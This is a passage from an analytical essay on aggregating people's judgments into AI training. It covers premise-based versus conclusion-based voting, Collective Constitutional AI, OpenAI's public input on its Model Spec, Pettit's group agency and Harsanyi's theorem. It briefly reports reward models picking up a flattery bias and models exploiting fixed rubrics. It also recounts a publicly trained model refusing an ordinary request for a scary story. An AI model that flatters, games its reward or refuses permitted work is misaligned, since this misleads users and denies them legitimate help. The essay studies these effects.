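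Combining this with the impossibility theorem for connected questions gives their Theorem 3. When at least three questions are connected in the way that theorem requires, no rule can accept every profile, always give consistent answers, treat people alike, be neutral between competing sets of answers and be free of manipulation. Theorem 3 doesn't exclude the unanimity rule that the court could use, which answers yes only when every judge does, because that rule isn't neutral. Among the 100 people, it would reject both conditions even though each has 70 supporters.

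A conclusion-based vote also gives voters no reason to lie, because the group votes only on the conclusion. With a single yes-or-no question and majority rule, a false vote can only help the side the voter opposes. The premise-based procedure offers less protection. Nobody can bring the group's answer on a premise closer to their own view by lying, but people who care only about the conclusion can still gain. For example, 21 of the 30 people who think the information is dangerous but easy to find could claim that it is harmless. Support for the first condition would then fall to 49, and the assistant would answer. Minimum total disagreement is easier to exploit in this case. If just 11 of the 30 claimed that the information was harmless but hard to find, the total disagreement for that set of answers would fall to 118, just below the 120 for refusing.

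Rating scales offer a simpler way to manipulate the result. For their dataset of public criteria, Hitzig and colleagues asked participants to rate each criterion from −10 to 10 and then averaged the ratings. A participant who mildly favoured a criterion, and expected others to rate it lower, could raise the average by claiming a 10. With a median, exaggerating would achieve nothing, because how far a rating lies above or below the median doesn't affect it.

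Dietrich and List note that whether people use these openings depends on how much they know about each other's judgments and whether they care about being truthful. Paid raters who work alone usually know little about how others will vote and have no obvious stake in the result. An organised group taking part in an open consultation might have both the knowledge and the motive.

### Which procedure finds the right answer

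If the conditions are matters of fact, we have a reason to prefer the procedure that is more often right, even if it overrides more people. Bovens and Rabinowicz examined which procedure is more often right in *Democratic answers to complex questions* (2006). Dietrich and List cite that paper as one of the works behind the premise-based approach.

In a simple model, 101 people judge two conditions. Each person is right about each condition 60% of the time, and all of the judgments are independent. The group's chances of reaching the right conclusion are as follows.

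| What is true | Premise-based | Conclusion-based |
|---|---|---|
| Both conditions hold | 96% | 0.2% |
| Only one holds | 98% | nearly 100% |
| Neither holds | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |

The conclusion-based vote does so badly in the first row because only about 36% of people get both conditions right. If each condition independently has a 50% chance of holding, the premise-based procedure is right about 98% of the time overall. The conclusion-based procedure is right about 75% of the time, about as often as a group that always answered no.

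The advantage depends on the size and competence of the group. With three people who are each right 70% of the time, both procedures are right about 81% of the time. With 101 people who are each right 40% of the time, the premise-based procedure drops to about 50%, while the conclusion-based vote stays at 75%. The premise-based procedure drops because it reliably gets both conditions wrong.

The model strongly supports overriding the 60 when it is applied to the 100 people. If each person were right 60% of the time, and each condition had a 50% chance of holding before the vote, a vote of 70 to 30 would make the odds about eleven million to one that a given condition holds. But if people this accurate had judged independently, about 16 of them should have rejected both conditions, and none did. Their judgments are evidently linked somehow, so the enormous odds can't be trusted.

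Dietrich and List's Theorem 5 allows for some of this. It assumes only that people tend to be competent and that shared evidence misleads most of them in some situations. Under the median rule, larger groups are still more reliable than smaller ones, but their reliability levels off below certainty. Dietrich and List expect a premise-based procedure to do reasonably well on the premises for the same reason. Their main worry is that the result depends on which questions count as premises. If the 100 people treated "dangerous" and "refuse" as the premises, they would accept the first, reject the second and deduce that the information must be easy to find. That would be perverse for a policy on refusals, where the conditions are plainly the reasons for refusing. But in a complex system such as the economy or the climate, it may be unclear which questions are premises and which are conclusions.

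The calculation also applies only to questions that have a correct answer. It doesn't justify overriding people who agree with others about how dangerous the information is but will accept more danger.

### How closely training follows these procedures

Training on written principles looks premise-based, and so does training on rubrics, which are lists of criteria for scoring a reply. *RubricHub* (2026) offers about 110,000 rubrics and uses the scores both to filter training examples and as a reward in reinforcement learning. Training on comparisons of whole replies looks conclusion-based, since a rater picks the better reply and need not give reasons.

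Helping to write an assistant's principles is less like voting on a court than it looks. Judges take the law as given and vote on the facts of a case, whereas the public votes on something more like the law, and a model then assesses the facts. People may agree almost unanimously that an assistant should avoid harm, for example, but they don't vote on whether a particular reply is harmful.

Rubrics also usually add up points, whereas a court's conditions lead to a conclusion by logic, and adding avoids the contradiction. Suppose one person gives a reply 6 points for including a warning and 2 for being brief, and another gives it 0 and 8. Both totals are 8. Averaging the scores for each criterion first gives 3 and 5, which also add up to 8. So if people rate criteria honestly, and what they want from a reply really is the sum of those ratings, a developer gets the same result by averaging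 the scores for each criterion or the total scores. The GDP estimates in the earlier example went wrong because the experts' figures had to be multiplied.

The problem returns when a developer uses a cut-off, such as keeping only the four highest-rated criteria. The other criteria then no longer count towards people's totals, and the remaining four may favour a reply that most people would have scored lower with all the criteria included. A majority vote on whole replies can also give a different result from an average, because it doesn't measure how strongly people feel.

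Raters can compare replies without giving reasons, but a reward model trained on their choices has to score replies that no rater has seen, so it must learn which features predict those choices. Researchers at OpenAI warn that such models can pick up artefacts of the labelling process, including a bias towards flattery or superficial style. To find out what a reward model has learned, they search for a written rubric that agrees with it as closely as possible. The rubric supplies reasons only after the raters have chosen, and none of the raters voted for those reasons.

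Some methods mix the two approaches. Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues (2025), in *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons*, argue that models learn to exploit a fixed rubric and that such a rubric misses qualities that start to matter only during training. Their method compares replies throughout training to update the criteria. A public vote on the original rubric wouldn't cover criteria added later.

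Voting is also only a small part of how people could influence an AI system. Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026), in *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, list collective decisions that come up throughout development, including whether to build the system, what data to collect, who labels it and what the training should reward. A few people usually make these choices centrally. Bachmann and colleagues also point out that the people who label data are typically not those the system affects. Even a fair count of raters' votes could therefore leave out most of those with a stake in the result.

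### Collective Constitutional AI

*Collective Constitutional AI* (Huang, Siddarth and colleagues, 2024) describes an experiment by the AI company Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project, a group that works on public participation in technology. They gathered principles from 1,002 American adults through a public vote and trained a model on the result. Newer models have long since replaced it. The sample was representative by age, gender, income and geography. A screening step removed people who had not recently read about generative AI or discussed it with friends or family, because pilots without this step had produced a lot of spam.

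Participants used Polis, an online platform where people vote on short statements and can add their own. The researchers supplied the first 21 statements, seven of them based on Anthropic's existing principles. They asked each participant to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement, to discourage duplicates and nonsense. Participants contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

Moderators then cut the statements to 275. They removed duplicates and statements that were irrelevant, unintelligible, hateful or offensive, but tried to rewrite unclear statements instead of deleting them. For example, they removed as irrelevant a statement that the AI should report illegal activity, which the model had no way of doing. Most of this was routine, but deciding what counts as offensive can exclude some people's views.

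To choose among the remaining statements, Huang and colleagues used a measure called group-aware consensus. An algorithm sorted participants by their voting patterns and found two opinion groups. A statement's score was the estimated chance that a random member of the first group agreed with it, multiplied by the same chance for the second group:

Consensus score = P(agree | group A) × P(agree | group B)

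Statements were added in order of score, highest first, until the new constitution contained 95 distinct ideas, as many as Anthropic's own. This put the cut-off at 0.723, which a statement could reach with just over 85% agreement in both groups, or with unanimity in one and at least 72.3% in the other. Since the median score was 0.70, more than half of the statements fell short.

The measure protects minorities that the algorithm identifies as groups. Suppose one group contains 90% of participants and 95% of its members like a statement, but only 70% of the smaller group do. The score is 0.665, so the statement fails despite about 92% support overall. Each member of the smaller group has far more power to block a statement than each member of the larger one. A minority spread evenly across both groups gets no such protection. If 10% of participants object to a statement and are split evenly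 between two equal groups, the score is 0.81 and the statement passes.

A veto of this kind can only block principles, not add them. One of the researchers' starting statements favoured the common good over individual rights, and another favoured individual liberty over collective welfare. Both failed for lack of consensus across the groups, so the constitution included neither. If the 100 people in the refusal example voted this way, with each camp as an opinion group, every statement would score zero because at least one camp rejects it completely, and the 100 people would have no collective view on danger, availability or refusal.

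Participants agreed on most of the rest. On an index running from 0 for unanimity to 1 for an even split, the median statement scored 0.25, or a split of roughly 87% to 13% if nobody passes. The final constitution had 75 principles, and about half of its ideas overlapped with Anthropic's. It emphasized objectivity and accessibility for people with disabilities more than Anthropic's did.

Huang and colleagues trained two models that differed only in their constitutions. The models scored about equally well on tests of mathematics and general knowledge, and people who tried them found little difference in helpfulness or harmlessness. The model with the publicly sourced constitution showed less social bias in all nine categories of a standard test.

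On survey questions, however, the public model's answers were less representative of American political opinion. Its scores were 2 to 3 percentage points lower than the other model's for every group, from very conservative to very liberal, so the drop did not favor one political group over another. Huang and colleagues think the scores were lower because the public model declined more often to give an opinion, probably because of principles about being unbiased.

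The constitution included no guidance on resolving conflicts between principles and gave them all equal weight, though Huang and colleagues acknowledge that people probably care about some more than others. One principle was to choose the response that was "least scary". When the researchers asked for a very scary story about death, the public model refused, while the other model wrote one. That looks very much like a premise-based result. A large majority approved of the principle, but nobody asked them about the reply itself, and quite possibly few of them would have wanted the refusal.

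### OpenAI's public input on the Model Spec

OpenAI's 2025 exercise worked in the other direction, using people's judgments of replies to derive written rules. Like earlier pilot studies, it had around 1,000 participants. About a third lived in the United States, and all could read English. For each of 5 to 20 prompts, they ranked four replies, explained their ranking and rated criteria for a good reply.

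To compare these rankings with the Model Spec, OpenAI had a reasoning model rank the same replies according to the document. The participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time on average. Agreement was high on honesty and fairness, and the disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. A minority could disagree much more often without changing this average much. If 90% of people agreed 83% of the time and the other 10% agreed only half the time, the average would still be about 80%.

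The researchers looked for changes to the document in two ways. In one, a reasoning model studied the disagreements, proposed new wording and kept the proposals that brought the document's rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' written explanations supported them. A change that mattered a lot to a few people and little to anyone else would probably not do well under either method. OpenAI did not ask the participants to approve the final proposals.

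OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally against safety policy and practical constraints. According to LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025), a news summary, OpenAI clarified that its models may produce political content "crafted for an unspecified or broad audience". It did not adopt a proposal to allow more political content tailored to particular people, despite substantial support, because of the risk of targeting individuals on a large scale. Participants also supported allowing erotica for consenting adults, but OpenAI postponed that decision pending more research.

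In these two cases, the company overrode a widely shared preference, and minority views played little part. The reason it gave about political targeting is serious, because participants judged one reply at a time and, as OpenAI notes, the study wasn't designed to make them consider effects across society. Still, the public's votes were advice that the company could choose to take or reject. Its *Our approach to the Model Spec* describes collective alignment as a way to keep humanity in control of how AI behaves, which seems to require more than an advisory vote.

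A follow-up in January 2026 used the same participants' criteria and kept the disagreements that the first analysis set aside. The dataset from Hitzig and colleagues covers 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. For a question about the economic advantages of polygyny in rural Senegal, the criteria with positive average ratings include avoiding moral or religious commentary and adding relevant Islamic context. Both criteria appear in the full version of the dataset but not in the core version.

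Hitzig and colleagues then tested how well the criteria predicted people's rankings of new replies. They recruited 685 of the original participants and 297 new ones from 31 countries. Scores based on the criteria matched the crowd's overall ranking better than they matched individuals' choices. Individuals chose the higher-scoring reply only a little over 60% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

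## Whether acting over time forces an agent to be consistent

The procedures compared so far combine votes on a fixed set of questions known in advance. A political party or an AI assistant faces questions one at a time and has to act on each before it knows the next. Pettit argues that a group in this position is under "enormous pressure" to make its judgments consistent, even when that means overriding its members. If this held for anything that pursues goals over time, it would hold for AI systems too, and people could lose influence over a system simply because it has to keep acting.

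### Pettit's argument

Pettit has in mind groups with a shared purpose, such as a trade union, a company or some friends planning a holiday, as opposed to the people who happen to be walking down a street. The argument goes like this:

1. To pursue a purpose together, people need shared judgments about what opportunities they have and what would work.
2. They usually reach these judgments through open discussion, so the group builds up a record of what it has accepted.
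3. Sooner or later a question comes up to which only one answer is consistent with the record.
4. The members may vote for a different answer, even if each of them has been consistent throughout. The group then has to choose between following its members and being consistent.
5. If it tolerates contradictions, its actions work against each other, and it can't credibly claim to be pursuing its purpose.
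6. A group that is neither effective nor credible loses its hold on its members and the respect of outsiders.
7. So the group has to try to keep its judgments consistent as a whole, which Pettit calls collectivizing reason.

The group could always restore consistency by dropping an old commitment, but Pettit thinks nobody would take such a group seriously. So the group will often have to decide a new question according to its past judgments, which amounts to a premise-based procedure with premises it adopted months earlier.

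The argument covers many groups that the courtroom examples don't. Friends and committees often agree on what to do without agreeing on why. They then have no shared reasons to vote on, so the discursive dilemma can't arise within a single decision. It can still arise over time, because their earlier decisions serve as premises for later ones.

In Pettit's example, a party votes in March not to raise taxes and in June to raise defence spending. In September it considers raising other spending.

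| | Raise taxes? (March) | Raise defence spending? (June) | Raise other spending? (September) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | No | Yes | No, reduce it |
| B | No | No, reduce it | Yes |
| C | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Majority | No | Yes | Yes |

If the party refuses to borrow, each member's programme can balance, but the majority's can't, because it raises both kinds of spending and leaves taxes unchanged.

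If the party follows its record, it turns down the extra spending in September, although B and C both want it and only A is opposed. C is in the majority this time but still loses, because C lost the vote on taxes in March. The party ends up with A's programme on every point.

If the issues had come up in a different order, the party would have ended up with another member's programme. If defence had come up last, the party would have had to cut it, which is B's programme, and if taxes had come up last, it would have had to raise them, which is C's. A chair could set the order to get a particular result, but the order may depend only on when each issue happened to arise. A member who foresees the outcome can also vote strategically. If B cares most about other spending, B could vote for higher taxes in March. The tax rise would pass with C's support, and the party could then afford what B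 wants in September.

The pressure Pettit describes therefore works against whoever disagrees with the party's record, which in September is two thirds of its members. An early win can protect a minority for years. Newcomers may do worst. Suppose someone who agrees with C replaces A after June. Two of the three members now want higher taxes, but the March pledge stands until the party is willing to break it in public.

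The strength of the pressure depends on how severely people punish contradictions. Pettit expects contradictions to make the party a laughing-stock but offers no data on this, and parties have won elections while promising both lower taxes and higher spending. Pettit accepts that a group may sometimes revoke a commitment or live with a contradiction, openly or covertly, and claims only that it can't do so as a general practice and remain effective.

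The dilemma also depends on the party voting yes or no. Suppose instead that the members name amounts, in billions. A wants no change in taxes, 10 more for defence and 10 less for everything else. B wants no change in taxes, 10 less for defence and 10 more for everything else. C wants 20 more in taxes and 10 more for each kind of spending. If the party takes the average each time, taxes go up by about 6.7 and each kind of spending by about 3.3. The budget would balance even if the party set the three amounts months apart, in any order, without checking its earlier decisions. Everyone would have equal influence on every question, though taxes would rise against the wishes of two of the three members.

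### Views that no member holds

Following the record can commit a group to something none of its members believes. When the premise-based procedure commits Pettit's three workers to the pay sacrifice they all oppose, their chair can truthfully announce that the group intends to forgo the money. No worker intends it at that moment, and they come to intend to go along only after the group has formed its own intention.

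*The normative standing of group agents* (2012) describes the view that List and Pettit developed from cases like this. On this view, groups literally have attitudes that can't be analysed in terms of their members' attitudes, yet good explanations never appeal to forces above individuals. In Pettit's version, a perfect copy of the members, including their judgments and their willingness to follow the procedure, would also reproduce the group and its judgments. The group's view depends entirely on its members, but its view on one question may depend on what they think about other questions.

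A group's view may also have more support than a vote shows. B and C might not believe that the party should hold down other spending, yet be willing to accept it as the party's position. Many organisations presumably rely on this weaker form of support.

List and Pettit don't want groups to apply the record mechanically. Flanagan (2017), in *What do aggregation results really reveal about group agency?*, discusses the "straw-vote procedure" from their book *Group Agency* (2011). The members vote provisionally on each new question. If the result contradicts what the group has already accepted, they consider all the ways to restore consistency, including changing an old judgment, and vote on which to adopt. Members need feedback about the record to do this, because they can't see that the group is about to contradict itself if they know only their own opinions.

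For a dissenter, this is better than having the record settle the matter, since it reopens questions that the dissenter lost. But it may not produce an answer. In September the party could drop the extra spending, reverse the June vote or reverse the March vote. These options lead to the complete programmes of A, B and C respectively, so each member would presumably vote for a different one. Flanagan notes that if the members held other opinions, the vote on how to revise could itself end in a cycle like Condorcet's, with no revision beating both of the others.

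Public consultations on AI have not always given people this kind of feedback. In OpenAI's 2025 exercise on its Model Spec, participants had no chance to give up a judgment after seeing how it fitted with their others.

### How much inconsistency a group can live with

Kornhauser and Sager think it is too demanding to require consistent reasons from groups. Suppose a legislature wants to justify each law by reasons it has voted for. One law makes sense only if A is true and B is false, a second only if both are false, and a third only if both are true. If the legislature passes all three, it has both accepted and rejected A, and done the same with B. Anyone who objects to one of the laws can then cite a reason the legislature accepted for another. The requirement therefore has to cover whole legislative programmes, and arguably those of later legislatures.

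Kornhauser and Sager doubt that any legislature could work this way. They ask whether a legislature that passes the second law a few years after the first has implicitly repealed the first by rejecting A. Real legislatures consider one statute at a time, in an order that depends on procedural votes that have little to do with the logic of the reasons. Pettit would accept that the demand extends over time, since the party example assumes it, but that example has only three questions, while a government has thousands.

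Kornhauser and Sager also doubt that a record shows which judgments should stay fixed. In one example, a third of a community opposes easing restrictions on abortion, a third favours it on grounds of equality, and a third favours it on grounds of personal autonomy. Two thirds therefore want the change, even though two thirds reject each reason for it. The people who want it may be far surer that the present law is unjust than of any principle that explains why. Kornhauser and Sager count as a reason whatever people are most durably committed to, and that can be the conclusion. Pettit's party could likewise decide that funding public services matters more than its tax pledge. It would be consistent whether it kept the pledge or the funding, so somebody still has to decide whose commitments are the firm ones.

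Flanagan's objection concerns how we find out what a group intends. List and Pettit hold that group intentions are rational. Since simple rules such as majority voting can produce contradictions, they conclude that some group intentions don't follow from the members' attitudes by any such rule. Flanagan replies that the only group intentions we can identify are those that come from a rule. A person can tell us what she intends, so we don't need to know what her neurons are doing. But a group can't speak for itself, and its spokesperson can only report what follows from the members' votes under the group's rule. Some of the intentions we can identify will therefore not fit the group's own reasons.

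Courts provide the evidence. In *National Mutual Insurance Co. v. Tidewater Transfer Co.* (1949), the US Supreme Court considered whether Congress could give residents of Washington, D.C. the same right as state citizens to sue citizens of another state in federal court. Three justices said that Congress could, although the District was not a state in the relevant sense. Two rejected that reasoning but said that the District did count as a state. The other four rejected both arguments. The law survived by five votes to four, even though a majority rejected each argument for it. Justice Frankfurter complained in dissent that "conflicting minorities in combination bring to pass a result", but people still credit the court with a decision.

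Flanagan accepts some limits on how inconsistent a group can be. If majority preferences among three options ran in a cycle, we would hesitate to say that the group intended any of them. Pettit allows for occasional contradictions, so their views are fairly close. The pressure to be consistent seems much stronger on a group's plans than on the reasons it gives for them. A party that has promised to spend money it doesn't have can't carry out its programme, but a court can issue a clear order without agreeing on why, because the losing side still knows what it has to do.

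An older tradition in economics and psychology, associated with Friedrich Hayek, Vernon Smith and Gerd Gigerenzer, gives another reason for doubt. On this "ecological" view, simple rules and habits can serve people well in the settings they suit, even if nobody checks that the resulting judgments are consistent. A firm might do well with sales and safety departments that hold incompatible views about risk, as long as each handles its own decisions.

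Consistency with the record doesn't make a group accurate either. *Epistemology in Group Agency* (2012), part of a symposium on List and Pettit's book in the philosophy journal *Episteme*, criticised parts of their method for judging how well groups form knowledge. Errors in a record can accumulate. If a group has a 90% chance of being right on each of ten independent questions, the chance that all ten answers are right is about 35%. A conclusion that depends on all ten could be consistent with the record and still rest on a mistake that a dissenter spotted years earlier.

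The philosopher Carol Rovane shares Pettit's view that groups can be persons, but they disagree about members who are torn between their own view and the group's. As Pettit describes Rovane's position, the individual and the group have roughly equal claims on what the member does, whereas Pettit gives the individual priority. B may have to accept that the party has rejected the extra spending, but B can still decide whether to campaign for the cuts or resign. This limits how far a group can override people, because it can act only through members who are willing to act for it.

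### From groups to trained models

List's *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* treats organised groups as a special case of artificial intelligence, with people in place of electronics. List defines an agent as something with states that represent how things are, states that represent how it would like them to be, and a capacity to act on both. Both companies and robots can meet these conditions. List adds that groups and AI systems both tend to combine inputs from different sources, and that they need to meet certain standards of rationality as a whole to function well. This is close to Pettit's conclusion, but List mentions it only in passing and leaves the details for further work.

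List also points out a difference between groups and AI systems that matters for dissenters. Members make up a group, and their attitudes and its procedures together fix the group's attitudes, whereas people only have a causal influence on an AI system. Two developers could train different models on the same ratings and get systems that disagree, because the models had learned different things beforehand. List acknowledges having no impossibility theorem for AI like the ones for groups. The theorems about connected questions apply to a developer who turns raters' votes into one set of labels, but not directly to what the finished model does.

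Pettit's point about effectiveness applies best to AI agents that work on long tasks. If a coding agent stores data in one format and later writes code that expects another, the program won't run. The agent needs to stick to its plan or revise it deliberately. But this consistency concerns technical choices within a task, and a model could have it regardless of what it learned from raters about refusals or politics.

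The idea of a single record fits AI assistants less well. Anyone can compare what a party said in March with what it said in June, but an assistant holds a vast number of separate conversations, and contradictory advice to two strangers needn't stop either of them from getting what they came for. The text so far serves as a record within one conversation, but the closest thing to a record across conversations is the developer's written rules, and a model can work even when those rules conflict. The public constitution in Huang and colleagues' experiment contained unresolved conflicts, and the model trained on it still did about as well on general tests as its counterpart.

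A model's users might leave in disgust, as a party's members might. They compare answers and complain when the model refuses one person and helps another with the same request, and the developer has its own reasons to avoid looking arbitrary. So the developer, which decides what to train, is under some pressure to be credible. It can also change many of the model's commitments at once by retraining it, which no party congress could match. If it treats its published rules as fixed and consults the public only on additions, the people it consulted first will have more influence than those it consults later, much as in the party.

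Pettit counts people as endorsing a group's decisions if they could leave the group or contest its decisions and choose not to. Raters aren't members of a model, and they have usually finished their work before anyone uses it, so they can't resign or refuse to carry out its decisions. A party that overrides a faction too often may lose that faction, but a model keeps working whatever its raters think of it.

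Some AI systems might not face this pressure. A poll can find that the public wants lower taxes, more defence spending and more spending on everything else, and Pettit notes that nobody can fairly criticise the public for this as they would a political party. A system that only reports how people are divided is like such a poll. An assistant that adapts to its users' tastes isn't contradicting itself either. Kornhauser and Sager observe that one person has no reason to reconsider her preferences because another's are different, and an assistant can follow a single consistent rule by giving each user the style of answer she likes. The pressure remains when a system has to act the same way for everyone, such as when it decides whether some information is too dangerous to give out.

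### Consistency in language models

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, tested whether language models have consistent preferences. They repeatedly asked models which of two described outcomes they would prefer, then checked each model's choices for cycles (preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A) and tested how well a single scale of values could account for them all. Larger and more capable models had fewer cycles, and a single scale fitted their choices better.

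Larger models may have fewer cyclic preferences because they understand the options better, and so recognise the same outcome under different wordings, rather than because of the pressure that Pettit describes. Money-pump arguments hold that an agent with cyclic preferences will accept a series of trades that leaves it worse off. This gives a trading agent a reason to avoid cycles, but it doesn't show that larger models have fewer of them for that reason.

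The measurements may also depend on how researchers ask the questions. *Randomness, Not Representation* (Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) tested the survey methods researchers use to study which cultures' values a model reflects, and found that small changes in question format could change the results considerably. Forced choices are especially worrying because a model that is indifferent between two outcomes still has to pick one, and a slight habit of picking the first option can look like a preference. A consistent scale within one format is evidence of a pattern, but it's weaker evidence that the model has values it would act on elsewhere.

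Neither paper shows that more consistent models give minorities less influence. Mazeika and colleagues tested whether each model's choices were consistent with one another. A model could pass that test with the majority's ranking, a minority's ranking or one built from everyone's average scores. To test for a link, researchers would need to train models on data from a known population, make some more consistent than others, and check how much each group's input still affected the answers.

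Some ways of rewarding consistency would disadvantage a minority. Suppose an assistant gives the majority's answer to a controversial question 75% of the time and the minority's answer 25% of the time. An evaluator asks the question twice and rewards the assistant if the two answers match. If p is the chance of the majority's answer, the chance of a match is p² + (1 − p)². This is 62.5% when p is 75%, 82% when p is 90%, and 100% when p is 100%. Whenever p is above one half, raising it increases the reward, so training on this reward alone would push the assistant towards giving only the majority's answer.

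A reward for logical consistency between questions need not have this effect. In the negligence case, a model could report how much support each claim has among the three judges instead of issuing a verdict. It would report two thirds for causation, two thirds for a duty of care and one third for both together. These figures are consistent because they are averages of consistent opinions, with each judge counted equally. The groups Pettit describes can't do this because they form only yes-or-no judgments. A language model can, and it would have to override a majority of the judges on some question only if it had to give consistent yes-or-no answers.

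## How the weight given to each source is set and can shift

Averaging the three judges' opinions avoids contradictions, but someone still has to decide how much each judge counts. Giving one judge 98% of the weight would produce figures just as consistent as giving each a third. An agent that acts on averages needs a weight for each of its sources. Economists have studied since the 1950s where such weights could come from.

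### Harsanyi's theorem

Harsanyi (1955), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, proved that under two requirements an agent acting for several people must maximise a weighted sum of their utilities. One requirement is that the agent and each person follow expected utility theory. On this theory, we can give every outcome a number, its utility, so that someone prefers whichever prospect has the higher average utility, with each outcome counted by its probability. Gustafsson and Kowalczyk (2025), in *Harsanyi's Utilitarian Theorems without Tears*, list the four axioms behind it:

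- Completeness: of any two prospects, at least one is at least as good as the other.
- Transitivity: if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C.
- Independence: if A is better than B, mixing the same chance of C into both doesn't change that.
- Continuity: if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is better than B, and another is worse.

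The other requirement is a Pareto condition. If everyone finds one prospect at least as good as another, the agent must too, and if someone also finds it better, so must the agent. The theorem concludes that the agent's utility has the form

U = a₁U₁ + a₂U₂ + … + aₙUₙ + a constant,

where Uᵢ is person i's utility and aᵢ is that person's weight.

Gustafsson and Kowalczyk derive this for two people and some fruit. Ann and Bob both like bananas best (utility 1) and coconuts least (utility 0). Say Ann's utility for an apple is 0.6, meaning that she would as soon have the apple as a 60% chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut. Bob's utility for a strawberry is 0.5. The agent gives 1 to both getting bananas, 0 to both getting coconuts, 0.7 to a banana for Ann and a coconut for Bob, and 0.3 to the reverse. These numbers settle how good it is to give Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry:

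1. One coin toss gives Ann an apple and Bob a strawberry on heads, and coconuts to both on tails. Another gives Ann an apple and Bob a coconut on heads, and Ann a coconut and Bob a strawberry on tails. Each person has the same chances either way, so both are indifferent and the agent must be too.
2. An apple for Ann with a coconut for Bob is worth 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42, because Ann would as soon have a 60% chance of a banana and Bob gets a coconut regardless.
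3. By the same reasoning, a strawberry for Bob with a coconut for Ann is worth 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15.
4. The two tosses are equally good, so half the unknown value equals half of 0.42 + 0.15. The value is therefore 0.57, which is 0.7 times Ann's utility plus 0.3 times Bob's.

The result still holds approximately if an agent violates the Pareto condition slightly. Nascimento (2025), in *On the stability of utilitarian aggregation*, proves that if the violations stay within a fixed bound, the agent's utility stays within half that bound of some weighted sum.

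### What the theorem says nothing about

The weights of 0.7 and 0.3 were an assumption, and 0.99 and 0.01 would have satisfied the theorem equally well. What it rules out depends on which Pareto condition the agent meets. *Weymark's Statement of Harsanyi's Social Aggregation Theorem* separates the versions:

| Pareto condition | Possible weights |
|---|---|
| If everyone is indifferent, so is the agent | Any, including negative |
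| If everyone finds A at least as good as B, so does the agent | Zero or positive |
| The same, and if someone also finds A better, so does the agent | Positive |

With a negative weight, the agent would treat a person's satisfaction as bad. With a weight of zero it would ignore them, and the middle condition allows this even for everyone but one person, who would then be a dictator. The strongest condition rules out a weight of zero for a person if there is some choice that only they care about. But it still allows a weight of one in a million, so an agent could meet the theorem's conditions and give a dissenter almost no influence.

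The theorem alone doesn't define equal weights, because the unit of a utility scale is arbitrary. If we measure Ann's utility from 0 to 10 instead of 0 to 1 and divide her weight by ten, the agent behaves as before. "Equal" therefore has no meaning until someone decides how Ann's scale compares with Bob's. Setting everyone's best outcome to 1 and worst to 0 is convenient, but it treats a person who barely cares the same as one who cares a great deal. *Harsanyi's simple "proof" of utilitarianism* notes that equal weights require an extra assumption, though Harsanyi thought that rational, impersonal preferences would lead to a plain average anyway.

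Equal weights also don't guarantee that a minority ever gets its way. In the video-game case, if each rater gains one unit from getting their way, engaging scores 3 and refusing scores 1, so the agent engages every time. The dissenter would win only by having more than three times as much at stake as each of the others. A weighted sum gives the agent no reason to alternate between the two options, since the same one scores highest each time.

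### When sources also disagree about facts

Harsanyi's argument assumes that people agree on the probabilities. Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser in 1979, and Philippe Mongin in 1995, showed that when people disagree about them, the Pareto condition leads to dictatorship, as Nakamura (2025) recounts in *When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?*

Suppose an agent ranks bets by combining the preferences of Ann, who thinks there is an 80% chance of rain tomorrow, and Bob, who thinks there is a 20% chance. One bet gives Ann a banana if it rains and a coconut if it doesn't. Ann prefers this bet to a lottery ticket that gives her a 79% chance of a banana and otherwise a coconut, but she prefers a ticket with an 81% chance to the bet. Bob gets a coconut in every case, so he is indifferent. If the agent gives Ann any weight, it has to rank these options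 as she does. The same holds for tickets even closer to 80%, so the agent must put the chance of rain at exactly 80%. If the bets are instead for Bob's banana, and the agent gives Bob any weight, it must put the chance of rain at 20%. It can't do both, so it must give either Ann or Bob a weight of zero.

With more people, the agent can give positive weight only to those who share a single set of probabilities. Suppose 90 people agree on the chance of rain and ten others hold various other views. An agent designed to include as many people as possible adopts the forecast shared by the 90 and gives no weight to the wishes of the other ten, even on matters unrelated to rain. The mathematics would also allow it to keep one of the ten and drop everyone else.

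Vaguer beliefs sometimes let the agent avoid ignoring anyone. If Ann accepts any probability from 60% to 90% and Bob any from 10% to 70%, an agent whose own range lies between 60% and 70% can give weight to both. Nakamura studies people who find some probabilities more plausible than others, without sharply dividing them into acceptable and unacceptable. With such people, the agent still has to ignore someone unless at least one set of probabilities is among everyone's most plausible. A slight difference is enough to force this, however much the views otherwise overlap.

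The usual remedy is to give up the Pareto condition where agreement rests on conflicting beliefs. *Aggregation for potentially infinite populations without continuity or completeness* (2019) follows Mongin's advice to combine people's opinions before combining their preferences. The agent might average the two forecasts, put rain at 50%, and then weigh Ann's and Bob's wishes equally. It would sometimes refuse Ann a bet she wanted, even though Bob didn't mind. That seems reasonable, because the bet isn't good for Ann if her forecast is wrong, and the agent doesn't stop counting anyone's wishes because of a mistaken belief.

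### Weights that follow people's predictions

Critch's *Toward negotiable reinforcement learning* (2017) takes the opposite approach. The agent judges each person's interests by that person's own beliefs instead of merging everyone's beliefs. *Servant of Many Masters*, by Critch and Russell later that year, develops this approach and shows that the weights must then change as evidence comes in.

In their example, Alice and Bob are about to receive a cake, which a robot will divide. Each gets utility 30 from a whole cake, 20 from half and 0 from none. Neither cares about its colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always cuts the cake in half, each expects 20. If it gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects 0.9 × 30 = 27. Given their own beliefs, both should prefer the second plan. A robot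 with fixed weights can't carry it out, because its choice wouldn't depend on the colour as the plan requires.

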